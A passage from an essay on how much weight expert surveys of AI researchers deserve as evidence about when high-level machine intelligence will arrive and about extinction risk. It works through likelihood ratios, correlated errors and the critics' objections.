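A finding can undermine a conclusion about researchers' opinions and barely affect a conclusion about the risk itself. Suppose a payment experiment showed that researchers who answer only if paid are mostly unworried. That would be a reason to think that less than half of the field puts the risk at 5% or more, but it would be evidence about the risk itself only if researchers' opinions are evidence about it. A critic who considers those opinions worthless therefore can't treat the UCL survey as reassuring because only 3.4% named existential risk as their main worry.

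Two results can also defeat each other. If one reliable person says that it is raining and another says that it isn't, Pollock thinks we should believe neither until we know more. Someone who regards HLMI and FAOL as the same event could likewise accept neither 2047 nor 2116 as its date, instead of merging the curves as Adamczewski did. But that would ignore what the two groups' answers have in common. In Adamczewski's rerun of the 2023 data, both average curves reach at least 20% by 2051, so a reader who trusts neither 50% date still has some reason to accept a chance of at least 20% by then.

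### How far a discounted poll should move a reader

A reader who isn't sure how good a poll is can give it less weight without ignoring it. In terms of odds, the rule for updating on evidence is

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false.

Suppose a reader's other evidence makes her 20% confident that HLMI will arrive by 2050, which is odds of 1 to 4. She sees a poll with an early date and at first assumes that such a result is three times as likely if HLMI is coming by 2050 as if it isn't. Her new odds are 3 × 1/4 = 0.75, which is a probability of 0.75/1.75, or 43%.

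After reading the critics, she gives the poll only a one in four chance of working as intended. If it works, it produces an early date 60% of the time when HLMI is coming by 2050 and 20% of the time when it isn't. If it is broken, it produces an early date 40% of the time in either case. The likelihood ratio is then

(0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.4) / (0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.4) = 0.45/0.35 = 1.3.

Her odds become 1.3 × 1/4 = 0.325, and her probability is about 25%. The same two ratios give these results for readers who start elsewhere:

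| Probability before the poll | After a poll worth 3 to 1 | After a poll worth 1.3 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 6% |
| 20% | 43% | 25% |
| 50% | 75% | 57% |
| 80% | 92% | 84% |

The discount matters a lot, but it can at most remove what the poll added, which is 23 points for the reader who started at 20%. If a reader decides that the poll is worthless, the likelihood ratio is 1 and she returns to where she started, whether that was 20% or 80%.

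Her estimate would fall below 20% only if the ratio were below 1, meaning that a result like this is more likely when HLMI isn't coming by 2050. Knowing which way a poll leans can produce such a ratio. Suppose that people at an AGI conference would name an early date 90% of the time if HLMI were coming by 2050, and 70% of the time if it weren't. If they named a late date anyway, the ratio would be 0.1/0.3, or one third, and her 20% would fall to 8%. Müller and Bostrom's AGI audience named 2040. On the same assumptions, that answer has a ratio of 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3, so it is weak evidence for an early date.

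She also has to check that her starting point doesn't already include the poll. If she is at 43% because she has been reading headlines about ESPAI for years, she should divide her odds by 3 before multiplying them by 1.3.

### What the faults leave standing

Of the three uses of a poll, refuting the claim that no AI researcher is worried is the least vulnerable to methodological flaws. Portfolio reports that 26% of the 1,489 people who answered an extinction question in 2024, or about 387, put the risk at 25% or more. A bad frame, a low response rate or a disputed curve doesn't change how those people answered. Hundreds of such answers would be nearly impossible if nobody were worried. Even if 99% of those people had misunderstood the question, about four would be left.

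AI Impacts says that the public would have a strong reason to feel reassured if nobody working in AI were worried. The poll removes that reason by showing that some researchers are worried, but it doesn't show that they are right. AI Impacts claims only that researchers' uncertainty makes a case for serious investigation.

Counts of opinion are more fragile, and they are also what a methodologist is most qualified to judge. Without taking a view on what AI will be able to do, a methodologist could confirm or correct the claim that half of the field puts the risk at 5% or more by varying the payment offered to respondents, following up with people who didn't answer, or randomising the question wording.

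A forecast has the same faults as a count, and it also depends on how good researchers' guesses are. For some decisions, though, a rough forecast is enough. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends that planners use forecasts to choose which scenarios to prepare for, as they would for a conflict over Taiwan, instead of debating exact probabilities. A commenter on Hanania's article similarly thought that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for much the same effort to make the chance far smaller.

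If the commenter is right, most of ESPAI's faults matter little for policy, because few of them could plausibly change the median by a factor of eight. Number format is the exception, since a policy that makes sense at either 2% or 17% may waste money at 1 in 30 million.

Another commenter pointed out that some respondents who gave low estimates were surely allowing for the possibility that governments will ban or restrict the technology. Those estimates can't be used to argue against restricting it. Pollsters would have to ask for the risk with and without new regulation to know how much of the optimism depends on this possibility. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends more conditional questions, because a government can learn little from a bare probability about whether its actions would change the outcome.

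### Whether the guesses carry any information

Dietterich would put very little weight on the forecasts. He told Scientific American that he doesn't think most respondents perform a careful risk analysis, and nobody asks them to back up their predictions. A numerical answer doesn't prove that the respondent had a basis for it. Ballantyne describes a study in which middle-school pupils found, among their ordinary maths problems, a question that described a ship carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked for the captain's age. About three quarters gave a number. One pupil, who had answered 36, explained that this is what you do with problems like that.

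Asking thousands of people helps less than it seems to. AI Impacts concedes that the answers vary so widely that individual respondents must be fairly inaccurate on average, though it adds that the group's aggregate could still be good. Averaging does cancel errors that point in different directions, but it can't cancel errors that respondents share because they read the same papers and watched the same films. If any two respondents' errors have a correlation of ρ, then n guesses are worth only

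n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.1, the 1,321 answers to the general extinction question in 2023 are worth about 10. Nobody can measure the correlation, because nobody knows the true risk. A critic could therefore reasonably say that the whole poll is worth no more than the quick guesses of ten researchers who had never met.

Katja Grace's best argument for giving the survey results some weight is that policy has to rest on somebody's guess. That is a good reply to anyone who would replace the 5% risk estimate with 0%, but it doesn't show that the researchers' guess is the best available. Superforecasters, or panels whose members have to explain their reasoning, might do better.

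The researchers' 2016 forecasts were close on how many narrow tasks AI would manage within a few years, which is some evidence that they can foresee AI progress. That short record helps a little in judging their dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but it is almost no help in judging their estimates of extinction risk.

Grace and Dietterich disagree more about what to believe for now than about what to do. Dietterich wants funders to pay for research that carefully assesses each risk and benefit. Grace writes that the right response to the survey's rough estimates is often urgent and more dedicated analysis, not action on the exact numbers. Such an analysis would still rely on expert guesses about how capable future systems will be and how well people will control them.

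For HLMI dates, a likelihood ratio between 1.3 and 2 seems fair, since the respondents understand the technology and were about right on the overall pace of narrow tasks. For extinction, the ratio should be closer to 1, because the respondents have no track record of forecasting anything similar, they probably share many of their errors, and much of the answer depends on politics and war. A reader who thought the risk was negligible because she assumed the experts thought so no longer has that reason. But a median of 5% or 10% should barely change the estimate of someone who had already formed her own view from the arguments.
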